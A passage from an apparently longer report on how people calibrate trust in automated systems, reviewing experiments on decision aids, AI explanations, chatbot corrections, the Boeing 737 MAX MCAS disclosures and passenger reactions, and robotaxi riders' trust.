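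In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who learned the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more, whether the rate was low or high. Their equal trust in the two versions may have been well calibrated, because the experimenters had kept the system's overall reliability the same in both.

Showing people how an aid's record compares with their own has worked better. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them feedback and training that let them judge their own skill. People then tended to ignore the algorithm on easier tasks and rely on it on harder ones. According to a summary in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, continuous feedback also stopped students from underusing a superior aid in the soldier task, even when they could not see its individual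 answers.

In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked people to evaluate an AI system's performance critically, hoping they would learn when to rely on it. In their experiment with 234 participants, people relied on the system less but became no better at judging when to rely on it. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put people off.

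### Errors on easy tasks, and errors by algorithms

In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested whether some errors reduce trust more than others. Participants in two experiments searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on trials that people find easy or on those they find difficult. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

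In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they needed the most help. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

People seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses an obvious target must be poor at finding hidden ones. That would usually be a sensible inference about a human colleague, but the targets that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for people, so missing an obvious one can be weak evidence of how it performs on others. People are also more likely to notice the error when an aid misses an obvious target. An aid that fails only on difficult trials may keep their trust partly because they can't tell that it was wrong.

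Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators about an aid's specific functional limitations so that they could compare its accuracy with their own. For instance, a person who knows that an aid performs poorly on partly hidden targets can check those and leave the rest to the aid. Such an explanation could help people calibrate their trust by showing them which situations warrant it.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied what they called algorithm aversion. Participants saw a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose which forecaster to bet on. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

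The people who had seen the most evidence of the model's superiority could therefore make a worse choice than people who had seen none. A lack of performance feedback cannot explain this undertrust. One possibility is that people expect a model to be nearly perfect but expect a human to make mistakes, as the students at Cameron did when they predicted 14 errors for the aid and 46 for a person.

### Showing people the limits of an AI system

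Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether warning people about an AI system's limitations improves the calibration of their trust. The system estimated whether a mole was melanoma, a skin cancer. In the UK, 418 members of the public each rated 15 of its predictions, each shown with the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result.

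Five groups got different introductions. One saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the prediction even though the mole was the same.

The warning had no reliable effect on people's trust in the system as a whole. It affected their ratings of individual predictions, but inconsistently. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the system's performance. After adjusting for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, they found that the warned group's calibration differed from that of the group shown no examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Positive and negative examples had similar effects.

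The set of 15 cases that a person saw mattered far more, accounting for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the system's performance. The introductions accounted for about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues took this as a sign that people had noticed differences in prediction quality. But the distance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, because the system's performance varied. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people's trust did not follow performance closely.

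Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But people never learned which moles were cancerous. They had only a short lesson on recognizing melanoma and the information on the screen to judge by, so they practiced rating predictions with little feedback on whether the predictions were right.

### Corrections and explanations during use

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) recorded the effects of correcting and explaining a chatbot's flaws while 15 people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A correction changes the chatbot's answer, while an explanation may leave a wrong answer in place. A researcher secretly altered some of the participants' prompts, either to insert flaws into the chatbot's responses or to have it correct or explain them.

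The software kept two scores between 0 and 1. The trust score depended mostly on whether the person accepted each response, and less on their ratings. The trustworthiness score started from the language model's result on a general knowledge test and changed when the hidden researcher recorded a flaw or an improvement. If the trust score was higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the software counted the person as overtrusting the system.

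When people were overtrusting, corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in six of six steps. Explanations that added information without changing whether the answer was correct narrowed it in one of four. The comparison favors corrections partly because the software counted a correction as evidence of trustworthiness but did not count that kind of explanation. It cannot show which works better, because there were so few steps and corrections and explanations were not randomly assigned.

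Changes in people's trust are more informative. The trust score rose after three of the four explanations even though the answers had not improved, much as it did for the students in the soldier studies. It also rose after three of the six corrections, but the gap closed in those cases because the system's score rose more. Improving a system can therefore reduce overtrust even if people become no more careful.

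People often missed or tolerated the flaws. Their trust score did not change after 16 of 25 recorded problems. A standing warning to verify the output also had little effect. When it appeared without any other intervention, trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where users were overtrusting. These users trusted too much, unlike students who gave up on a good aid after seeing it err.

### Depending on an expert's advice

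Many people affected by AI never use it themselves, such as a patient whose doctor consults an AI system before giving advice. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this position by having 157 people play a student who planned courses with a human advisor and could not check the advice independently.

In half of the conditions, the advisor at first did not notice that the student had picked an invalid course. The advisor either later found the mistake using a rule book or asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or an AI assistant monitoring the session flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

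The mistake lowered trust in the advisor. When the advisor didn't use AI, the average rating fell from about 85 out of 100 without the mistake to 64 with it. When the advisor used AI, the rating fell from 83 to 67. People also became less willing to use the advisor again. The drops tended to be smaller with AI, but these differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

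Catching the mistake did not increase the students' trust in the AI assistant. Kim and colleagues conclude that people still held the advisor responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. The students also had little reason to credit the AI, because they were shown no explanation for its correction and could not verify it.

It is hard to tell whether the loss of trust was excessive. Some loss was reasonable because the advisor had missed something, but one session is a small sample. The result also complicates the idea that people forgive humans and punish machines, since participants lost trust in a human over a mistake that somebody had already fixed.

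### What participants could do with what they learned

The participants in these experiments had different amounts of information and control:

| Experiment | What could people learn about the system's performance? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003 | They watched the aid err, and some saw its overall record | Rely on the aid or on themselves |
| Ventura and colleagues | They saw scores and images but no diagnoses | Rate the predictions |
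| Ding and colleagues | They could judge responses by their own knowledge | Accept, reject or ask again |
| Kim and colleagues | They saw only the mistakes that the advisor or the AI revealed | Follow the advice, then say whether they would use the advisor again |

The students in the soldier task and the chatbot users had some of an operator's control, because they could refuse an answer. A student who learned that the aid failed on shadows could have ignored it whenever there was a shadow. The selective strategy that Liang and colleagues found also requires this kind of choice. A cyclist near a robotaxi cannot choose to have a human drive the easy streets and the machine drive the difficult ones. Given a specific explanation, such as that the car brakes for plastic bags, the cyclist can at most keep further back on a windy day.

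The course-planning students were closer to people without control, since they could not check the advice or direct the AI. But they had agreed to take part, they were dealing with someone whose job was to help them, and no real degree depended on the schedule. None of these experiments measured the trust of someone exposed to a physical risk from a machine working for someone else.

When explanations increase unwarranted trust, the danger may be greater for people who bear an AI's risks without controlling it. A student who trusts a bad aid too much can still discover the problem by comparing its answers with the slides or seeing the final score. A cyclist who hears a reassuring explanation of one sudden stop has little chance to compare it with the car's record, and might start riding closer even though the car is no safer than before.

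## The Boeing 737 MAX: a system pilots had not been told about

The participants in these experiments at least knew they were dealing with a machine that could err. Most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, did not know one of its automated systems existed until after it had contributed to a crash. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

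The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software that used no machine learning, and its designers could predict what it would do with any set of readings. Even so, the pilots had no explanation of its behavior, and the passengers had no control over it.

### What MCAS did and why it kept acting

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The older 737 sits too low for the MAX's larger engines to fit under its wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In that position, their thrust tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already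 high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, which US rules did not allow.

MCAS was meant to correct this. When the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on airspeed and altitude, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did so only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.)

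The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but the false reading would remain, so MCAS would start again. To end the cycle, the crew had to cut off the stabilizer's electric motor or extend the flaps.

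Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down, although it would have stopped the autopilot from making the same movement. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain why in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. A switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the motor when the pilot moves the column against it. Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who saw the nose dropping therefore had to know which system was driving the motor to predict whether pulling back would stop it. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, but it was unusually hard to avoid because most pilots had never heard of the mode.

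### What pilots knew before the crashes

In 2014 Boeing described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in a training presentation, but the information did not reach Southwest's pilots. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. Hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the crew's operations manual. He argued that crews would not notice the system and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The redesign had weakened his argument, but the House Committee found no evidence showing whether he knew about the change.

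Boeing also had a safety argument for not telling pilots about MCAS. It assumed that a faulty activation would look to them like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency in which the stabilizer moves on its own, and that they would respond within about four seconds. Pilots already had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer, so in theory they did not need to know the cause.

The argument had two weaknesses. A runaway stabilizer does not normally come with the many other alarms that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off. And in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, which Boeing did not tell airlines or pilots. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers asked about the system's reliance on a single sensor and about repeated activation, but their colleagues decided that crews could cope.

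### The two flights

On the Lion Air flight, a stall warning began shaking the captain's control column at takeoff and did not stop. Other alerts indicated that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS. The captain had the flaps partly extended again, which would have kept MCAS off. Someone then retracted them, and the published transcript of the cockpit recording does not show why.

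The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations by using the thumb switch each time. He never told the first officer he was doing this, and Barshi and colleagues suggest he may not have been fully conscious of it himself. He then handed over control. The first officer did not use the switch enough to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea. If the captain had known about MCAS, he might have been able to tell the first officer what to expect.

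Pilots could survive the fault without an explanation of it. The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed a faulty sensor, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. That crew used the runaway-stabilizer checklist and landed. But they did not record the continuous stall warning or their use of the checklist in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about them. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists this omission among the contributing factors.

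The Ethiopian crew had more information. On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots which symptoms to look for and to respond with the same checklist. It had deleted a mention of MCAS from the draft, reasoning that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Three days later, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of the system, which most MAX pilots had never heard of.

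Investigators disagreed about whether the information Boeing gave operators before the Ethiopian crash should have been enough. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, summarized in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, called the report's criticism of missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. It also thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported.

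But pilots had received only written instructions, with no formal training. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee that the FAA's long list of symptoms did not distinguish an MCAS failure from other problems. Both sides could be partly right, because a crew that has read about a system may know how to stop it and still not recognize it in time when several alarms are going off at once.

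### How pilots reacted

On November 27, 2018, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". The officials said that a single failure could not bring the system down, because the trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

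The objection seems sound even if one accepts Boeing's design philosophy. People can sometimes serve as a backup for a system they don't know about, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did, but less reliably than if they knew about it. The pilots wanted to know about software that could take control of the aircraft from them, not about every line of code.

In June 2019 the union's president, Dan Carey, told Congress that Boeing had made a "huge error of omission" by not disclosing MCAS to pilots. He called the lack of robust training for an MCAS failure the final fatal mistake. The union representing Southwest's pilots sued Boeing that October.

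These statements come from unions, one of them in a lawsuit, and do not measure how far individual pilots' trust fell. The complaints differ in kind from those in the Dutch survey of automation surprises, because the unions directed much of their anger at the company that had withheld the information. A pilot could reasonably start to wonder what else the manual left out, and finding the cause of one malfunction would not settle that doubt.

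### What passengers said they would do

Passengers had no checklist or thumb switch. Their main form of control was to choose another flight, and several surveys asked whether they would.

| Survey | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere Research, April 27 to May 1, 2019 | 2,000 US passengers who had flown a round trip in the past year | 14% would definitely fly in the MAX within six months of its return; at least 20% would definitely avoid it for that long |
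| Barclays, May 2019 | 1,765 people in Europe and North America who flew at least once a year | 19% would be comfortable boarding at once; 20% would wait a few months; 23% would wait a year or more; 21% would never be comfortable; 17% were unsure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, December 2020 | US adults | 57% were not likely to fly in it once told of its safety problems; 37% were likely to once it had been flying for six months |

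More than 40% of Atmosphere's respondents also said they would accept a more expensive or less convenient flight to avoid the MAX, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many fliers say they will avoid Boeing's 737 Max*. NDTV reported that 52% of respondents in the Barclays survey would rather fly in another type of aircraft. News reports often said that 44% of Barclays' respondents would wait at least a year before flying on the MAX. *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX* (Creedy, 2019) shows that nearly half of that 44% did not expect ever to be comfortable flying on it.

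The three surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend. The wording matters most for the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 57%, because people answered just after a pollster had reminded them of the problem. Kahn and Rucinski (2020), in *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on*, reported that only 39% of adults were familiar with the crashes and that 73% of those, or about 28% of all adults, could name Boeing as the manufacturer. Someone buying a ticket may get no such reminder, and only 3% said that the aircraft model was the most important factor in choosing a flight.

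The bank UBS tried to allow for this in a 2019 survey of 1,000 US residents, described in AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX* (2019). About 70% would hesitate to book a flight on the MAX, but only 12% of those with concerns said that continued safe operation could not address them, which implies that about 8% of the public would never fly in it. Two-thirds of respondents rarely checked the aircraft type. If only the other third of that 8% avoided the plane, they would make up a little under 3% of the public, close to UBS's own estimate of actual avoidance. Frightened people probably check more often than others, so this estimate may be too low, but it is still far below the headline figures.

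### Whether the aircraft flew full

In February 2020 Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, predicted that the MAX would soon be flying full. His article, *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), appeared in a magazine of the operations research society INFORMS. He cited earlier cases in which people had not done what they told pollsters they would do. After security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight in 2017, 44% of people aware of the incident said they would pay 30% more and change planes to avoid the airline, but United's traffic and profits rose.

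The closest precedent was the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which the FAA grounded for more than a month after a 1979 crash in Chicago. Within six months of the crash, traffic data showed no sign that US passengers were avoiding the plane. Barnett also expected pricing software to cut fares on MAX flights if they sold badly. Passengers attracted by the low fares would then have uneventful flights and lose their fear.

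Barnett took the opposing evidence seriously. Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018, and US air traffic in August 2002 was still 9% lower than in August 2001, the month before the September 11 attacks. Avoiding one type of aircraft is also much easier than not flying at all. But Barnett thought the MAX was different because passengers could imagine the earlier events happening again at any time, whereas the MAX would return only after experts agreed that its faults had been fixed.

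An early test was *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020), a master's thesis that Barnett supervised. It used airline seat maps to compare advance bookings on two American Airlines and Air Canada routes before and after the MAX's planned return, and found no statistically significant avoidance. However, some passengers do not pick a seat when they book, and few people were booking at all during the pandemic, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

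American Airlines resumed MAX flights on December 29, 2020. It told passengers in advance which aircraft they would fly on and let them switch at no extra cost. Skift (2021) reported that all but one of the airline's 14 MAX flights in the first week were more than 90% full. Its flights had averaged 65% full over the first nine months of 2020. But the week included the New Year holiday, and aviation enthusiasts filled some seats on the first day.

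Gol, the Brazilian airline that had brought the MAX back three weeks earlier, filled 81% of its seats that December, one percentage point less than a year before. But Calder (2021) pointed out in *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings* that this figure also covered Gol's older 737s, and that people flying during the pandemic may have been unusually tolerant of risk. By August 2021, Russell and Unnikrishnan had concluded from their reporting in *The 737 Max Is Back* that passengers were not afraid of the aircraft.

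Barnett's prediction therefore seems to have been right, but full flights are a poor measure of avoidance. Suppose a route has ten full flights a day, one of them on a MAX, and 40% of its passengers refuse to board a MAX. The other 60% could still fill that flight six times over. Avoidance would show up only if the MAX made up a large share of the flights, or if fares on it had to fall. The figures for American and Gol do not include fares.

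### What it means that passengers came back

Some passengers did regain their trust. Bachman (2020), in *The Boeing 737 Max faces an even tougher hurdle now*, quoted a traveler who thought so much scrutiny must have made the MAX safer than other aircraft. A former airline executive said he no longer had qualms about flying in it, though he would have had them between the second crash and the grounding. In surveys that Zhang cites, the share of people willing to fly in the MAX rose from 32% to 46% over six months in 2019, while 48% stayed fairly negative.

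But restored trust cannot be the whole explanation. The Reuters poll in which 57% of people said they were unlikely to fly in the MAX came out the day before American's first flight. Many passengers did not know they were boarding a MAX. Russell and Unnikrishnan found that this was true of most MAX passengers half a year after the plane's return. Even on American's first day, when the airline had notified customers, The Points Guy met travelers who learned of the aircraft type only at the airport.

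By then it was late to change plans, and a free rebooking offer would not help much if the next flight left too late. Henry Harteveldt, the head of Atmosphere Research, told Skift that few people would make a significant change at the airport because of the type of jet. He said those who wanted to avoid the MAX would do so when booking, and he thought far fewer people would avoid it than said they would. Bachman quoted one traveler who expected to fly on it eventually because he would have no other way to get where he was going.

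So the fact that passengers returned shows that they relied on the aircraft, in Lee and See's sense, but not how much they trusted it. Passengers also do not always choose the systems they use. They chose an airline, a time and a price, and many never decided whether to fly on a MAX. Before the first crash, no passenger could have made an informed decision about MCAS, because even the pilots did not know about it.

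Passengers' own experience could not show whether they were right to come back. According to Business Insider (2021), Boeing had counted more than 2,700 MAX flights by late January 2021, with no incidents. But even an aircraft that crashed once in every 100,000 flights, a terrible record for a modern airliner, would have about a 97% chance of completing 2,700 flights without a crash. The better evidence was the redesigned software, the new pilot training and the judgment of regulators and pilots. Passengers had to trust others for most of this evidence, including the FAA, which had approved the aircraft before the crashes.

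### The door-panel failure of January 2024

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The way the aircraft had been built caused the blowout, and automation played no part. Searches on the travel site Kayak that excluded the MAX 9 then rose 15-fold, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Business Insider's *Wary flyers are paying extra to avoid Boeing's 737 Max planes* (2024) collected reports of passengers paying extra to avoid the MAX.

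These searches are closer to behavior than poll answers are, but they do not show how many people changed their flights. A 15-fold rise could still mean few people if very few had used the filter before. The FAA had also grounded the MAX 9, so some people may have used the filter to avoid a cancellation. TravelPulse's *Kayak Reports Dramatic Uptick in Travelers Seeking To Avoid 737 Max Flights* reported that Kayak responded by making the filter more prominent and adding separate options for the MAX 8 and MAX 9. Travelers could then avoid the aircraft with much less effort than if they had learned at the gate that they were flying on one.

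Avoiding every MAX because of a loose panel on one makes sense only if the failures share a cause. MCAS and the panel had no technical fault in common. A passenger could still suspect that weak safety practices at Boeing contributed to both, but that suspicion would also apply to Boeing's other aircraft, which remain in the search results when the passenger filters out the MAX.

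## Passengers in robotaxis and simulated driverless cars

Like airline passengers, robotaxi riders cannot steer, but they get far more feedback on how the vehicle is performing. They can watch the road, feel every turn and stop, and often follow the car's planned path on a screen. A passenger on a 737 MAX, by contrast, could not see what MCAS was doing to the tail.

Researchers have studied these passengers on real roads and in simulators. The danger is real on the road, but researchers cannot ethically make the car fail on purpose. They can choose what goes wrong in a simulator, but participants know they cannot get hurt.

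### Trust during a first ride

*Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026), an on-road study in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how the rider, the system's design and the traffic affect trust over the course of a first ride. Rides in Guangzhou, in southern China, show how trust can change.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people who had never ridden in an automated car for a ride in a commercial robotaxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Each ride covered 15 km of city streets in about 40 minutes, with no safety driver. Before and after the ride, participants answered six questions, including whether they felt safe and whether they could confidently do other things instead of watching the traffic. Their average trust rose by 0.74 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval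 0.34 to 1.13).

Every ride went smoothly, and two experimenters sat in the car with each participant. We don't know how trust would have changed for someone riding alone, or after a failure.

A crash-free ride is also weak evidence about rare dangers, as the 737 MAX's early flights after its return to service were. Even a robotaxi that crashed once every 10,000 km, a terrible rate for a taxi, would complete 99.85% of 15 km rides without a crash.

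But besides seeing that the car didn't crash, riders saw how much distance it kept and whether it gave way to pedestrians. If such careful driving is associated with fewer crashes, as seems likely, some of the increase in trust was justified.

*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, a later paper by Wang, Hu and colleagues, has more on individual maneuvers. The researchers asked 30 first-time riders to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes, on a trip of the same length and with the same company as in the earlier study. The two studies' riders probably overlap, since both groups had the same mix of men and women and almost the same average age. The papers should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

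Trust fluctuated for 16 of the riders, trended upward for 11, stayed constant for two and trended downward for one. Riders mostly credited increases in trust to smooth, cautious driving, and they usually lost trust because the car had done something unexpected. One rider lost trust because the car did not slow down going downhill, another because it seemed to favor the middle lane, and another because of a lane change the rider called "very incomprehensible". One rider said that the car had cut across a bus's path at an intersection.

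Eleven riders also described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, for example around large trucks and street-sprinkling vehicles. These maneuvers often startled people, but some riders said that they had expected such maneuvers from a robotaxi and that their trust had not changed.

Cutting across a bus could well be an error, while staying in the middle lane may be sensible. The riders' comments are not a reliable way to tell errors from sensible driving, and nobody independently judged the maneuvers. The ratings therefore show which maneuvers lowered trust, but not whether the loss of trust was justified.

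A screen in the car displayed detected road users and the car's planned path. This gives riders some of what Lee and See call process information. One rider's trust rose when a small motorcycle appeared on the road and then on the screen. But displaying a detected motorcycle does not explain why the car changes lanes. More than half of the riders' comments about the screen were negative, and several people complained that it showed bicycles and much larger tricycles as the same size.

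### When a real ride goes wrong

In May 2026, a robotaxi drove San Francisco resident Elliot Slade through a highway construction zone, and none of the Guangzhou riders experienced anything like it. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade was about five minutes into a ride on Highway 101 with Waymo, an American robotaxi company, when the car reached the zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The robotaxi eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighborhood.

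Slade said he and his fiancé had feared for their lives, and he concluded in the car that the technology was "100% not ready". He took an Uber home. By the time of the report, he had ridden with Waymo only once and did not want to use it again.

His loss of trust was justified, at least for freeway construction zones. Records showed seven cases on Bay Area roads in one day that month, which suggests that the cause was in the cars' shared software. Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars and stopped using some freeways while it worked on the problem.

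It is harder to say whether Slade should also have lost trust in Waymo on ordinary streets. If the fault affected only freeway construction zones, avoiding the cars everywhere is an overreaction, as in the invented example of the robotaxi that failed at roadworks. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept encountering new situations they had no set way to handle. A rider could reasonably take one such failure as a sign of others elsewhere.

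Few riders seem to have had an experience this bad. F&I Magazine reported on a nationwide US survey by the research company J.D. Power, in which 47% of robotaxi riders said they had gained trust, 51% had kept the high trust they already had, and only 2% had lost trust. But riders have chosen to get in, so they probably start with more trust than most people. And if serious failures are rare, the share of riders who lost trust would be small even if everyone who experienced one lost trust completely.

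Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, mentions that riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Many riders do not know what to do when this happens. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders in China, aged 19 to 29, who had taken from one to more than 100 rides. Among the main problems they found were that riders were unsure how to respond to an emergency and lacked information about what the car was doing. Some riders were anxious about having less control, while others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because they drive cautiously and obey the law.

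Riders also treated the car as a semi-private place for personal activities. The Guangzhou experimenters had forbidden riders to use their phones, so those riders got more feedback on the car's driving than someone watching a film would. A habitual rider could take a hundred trips and see rather little of the driving, so the next sudden stop would be unexpected and hard to interpret.

### Correct driving with a wrong explanation

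An obvious remedy is for the car to explain its behavior, though its software can give a wrong explanation for a correct maneuver. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested how passengers would react to such errors. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated automated car in traffic. Many participants were students, and the average age was about 24. In one video, the car slowed for a pedestrian in the fog. In others, it drove around construction cones or avoided a vehicle that had cut in.

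Every scene came in three versions with identical driving. A voice and a dashboard display gave the explanation:

- In the accurate version, both the action and the reason were correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- In the wrong-reason version, the car was braking, as announced, but the explanation mentioned a cyclist instead of the pedestrian.
- In the version where both were wrong, the explanation was that the car was merging right because of a cyclist, when it was actually slowing for a pedestrian.

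Each participant saw nine scenes in all three versions, in random order. After each video, they rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving ability, all from 0 to 10. They also said whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
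| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People were less satisfied with wrong explanations, as expected. More surprisingly, their confidence in the driving also fell (bottom row), by about 1.5 points when the reason was wrong and 2.3 points when the action was wrong too, even though the car had driven exactly the same way. Judging by the standard errors that Kaufman and colleagues report, these drops are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Both are larger than the effect of an explanation on trust in the decision aid that was right 87% of the time.

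The implied danger of the mistake also mattered. For the version with the wrong action, Kaufman and colleagues asked what would have happened if the car had done what the explanation described. Merging right, for example, might have caused a crash, or only a wrong turn. Where the described action would have caused a crash, confidence in the driving was a further 0.45 points lower and satisfaction 0.46 points lower. Comfort also seemed to fall, by 0.38 points, but that difference was not statistically significant, and there was no detectable effect on the choice to take control.

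This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing different scenes, which may have differed in ways other than whether a mistake implied a crash. In the main comparison, people judged the same driving under different explanations.

Participants in that comparison saw each scene three times with only the explanation changing, which made the explanations stand out. They may have relied on them more than a passenger would on a single trip. The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show whether people trust a car that sometimes gives wrong reasons less than one that gives none.

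Participants rated their general trust in automated vehicles before and after the whole session, and it did not detectably change. However, they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions. A passenger could thus lose confidence in a car during a maneuver and still trust the technology about as much afterwards.

### Whether a wrong explanation should lower confidence in the driving

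Kaufman and colleagues call the drop in confidence surprising because the driving stayed the same. The drop was a mistake if participants were rating only the driving in the video. But a passenger also wants to know how the car will drive next, and a wrong explanation can be evidence about that.

Suppose one in ten cars has faulty perception, meaning that its software often misidentifies what the sensors detect. If the explanations draw on the same software, a faulty car might name the wrong obstacle in 20% of its explanations and a sound car in 2%. After one wrong explanation, the chance that the car is faulty rises from 10% to

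(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

But if separate software writes the explanations and makes just as many mistakes in a sound car as in a faulty one, a mistake leaves the chance that the car is faulty at 10%. A passenger who loses confidence in the driving because of that mistake is undertrusting it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same mistake can justify a large change in trust or none at all, depending on how engineers have connected the explanation software to the driving system. Passengers usually have no way to find out how the two are connected.

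About two-thirds of the explanations participants got were wrong, yet the car handled one difficult scene after another correctly. By the end, an attentive participant might have concluded that wrong explanations were not a sign of bad driving. The average ratings don't show whether anyone drew that conclusion.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, so that passengers can judge each on its own. They point out that separate indicators would be misleading if the explanation and driving systems were connected.

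If a bad explanation lowers passengers' opinion of good driving, a fluent and accurate one might also make poor driving look better. The experiment did not test this because it included no bad driving, but the students in Dzindolet's soldier task trusted even a poor aid more once they knew why it might err. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, discusses cars that talk with their occupants and warns that plausible wording "can alter confidence without changing competence". A company could then raise its passengers' trust by improving the way the car talks, without improving its driving.

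### Explanations before and after the car acts

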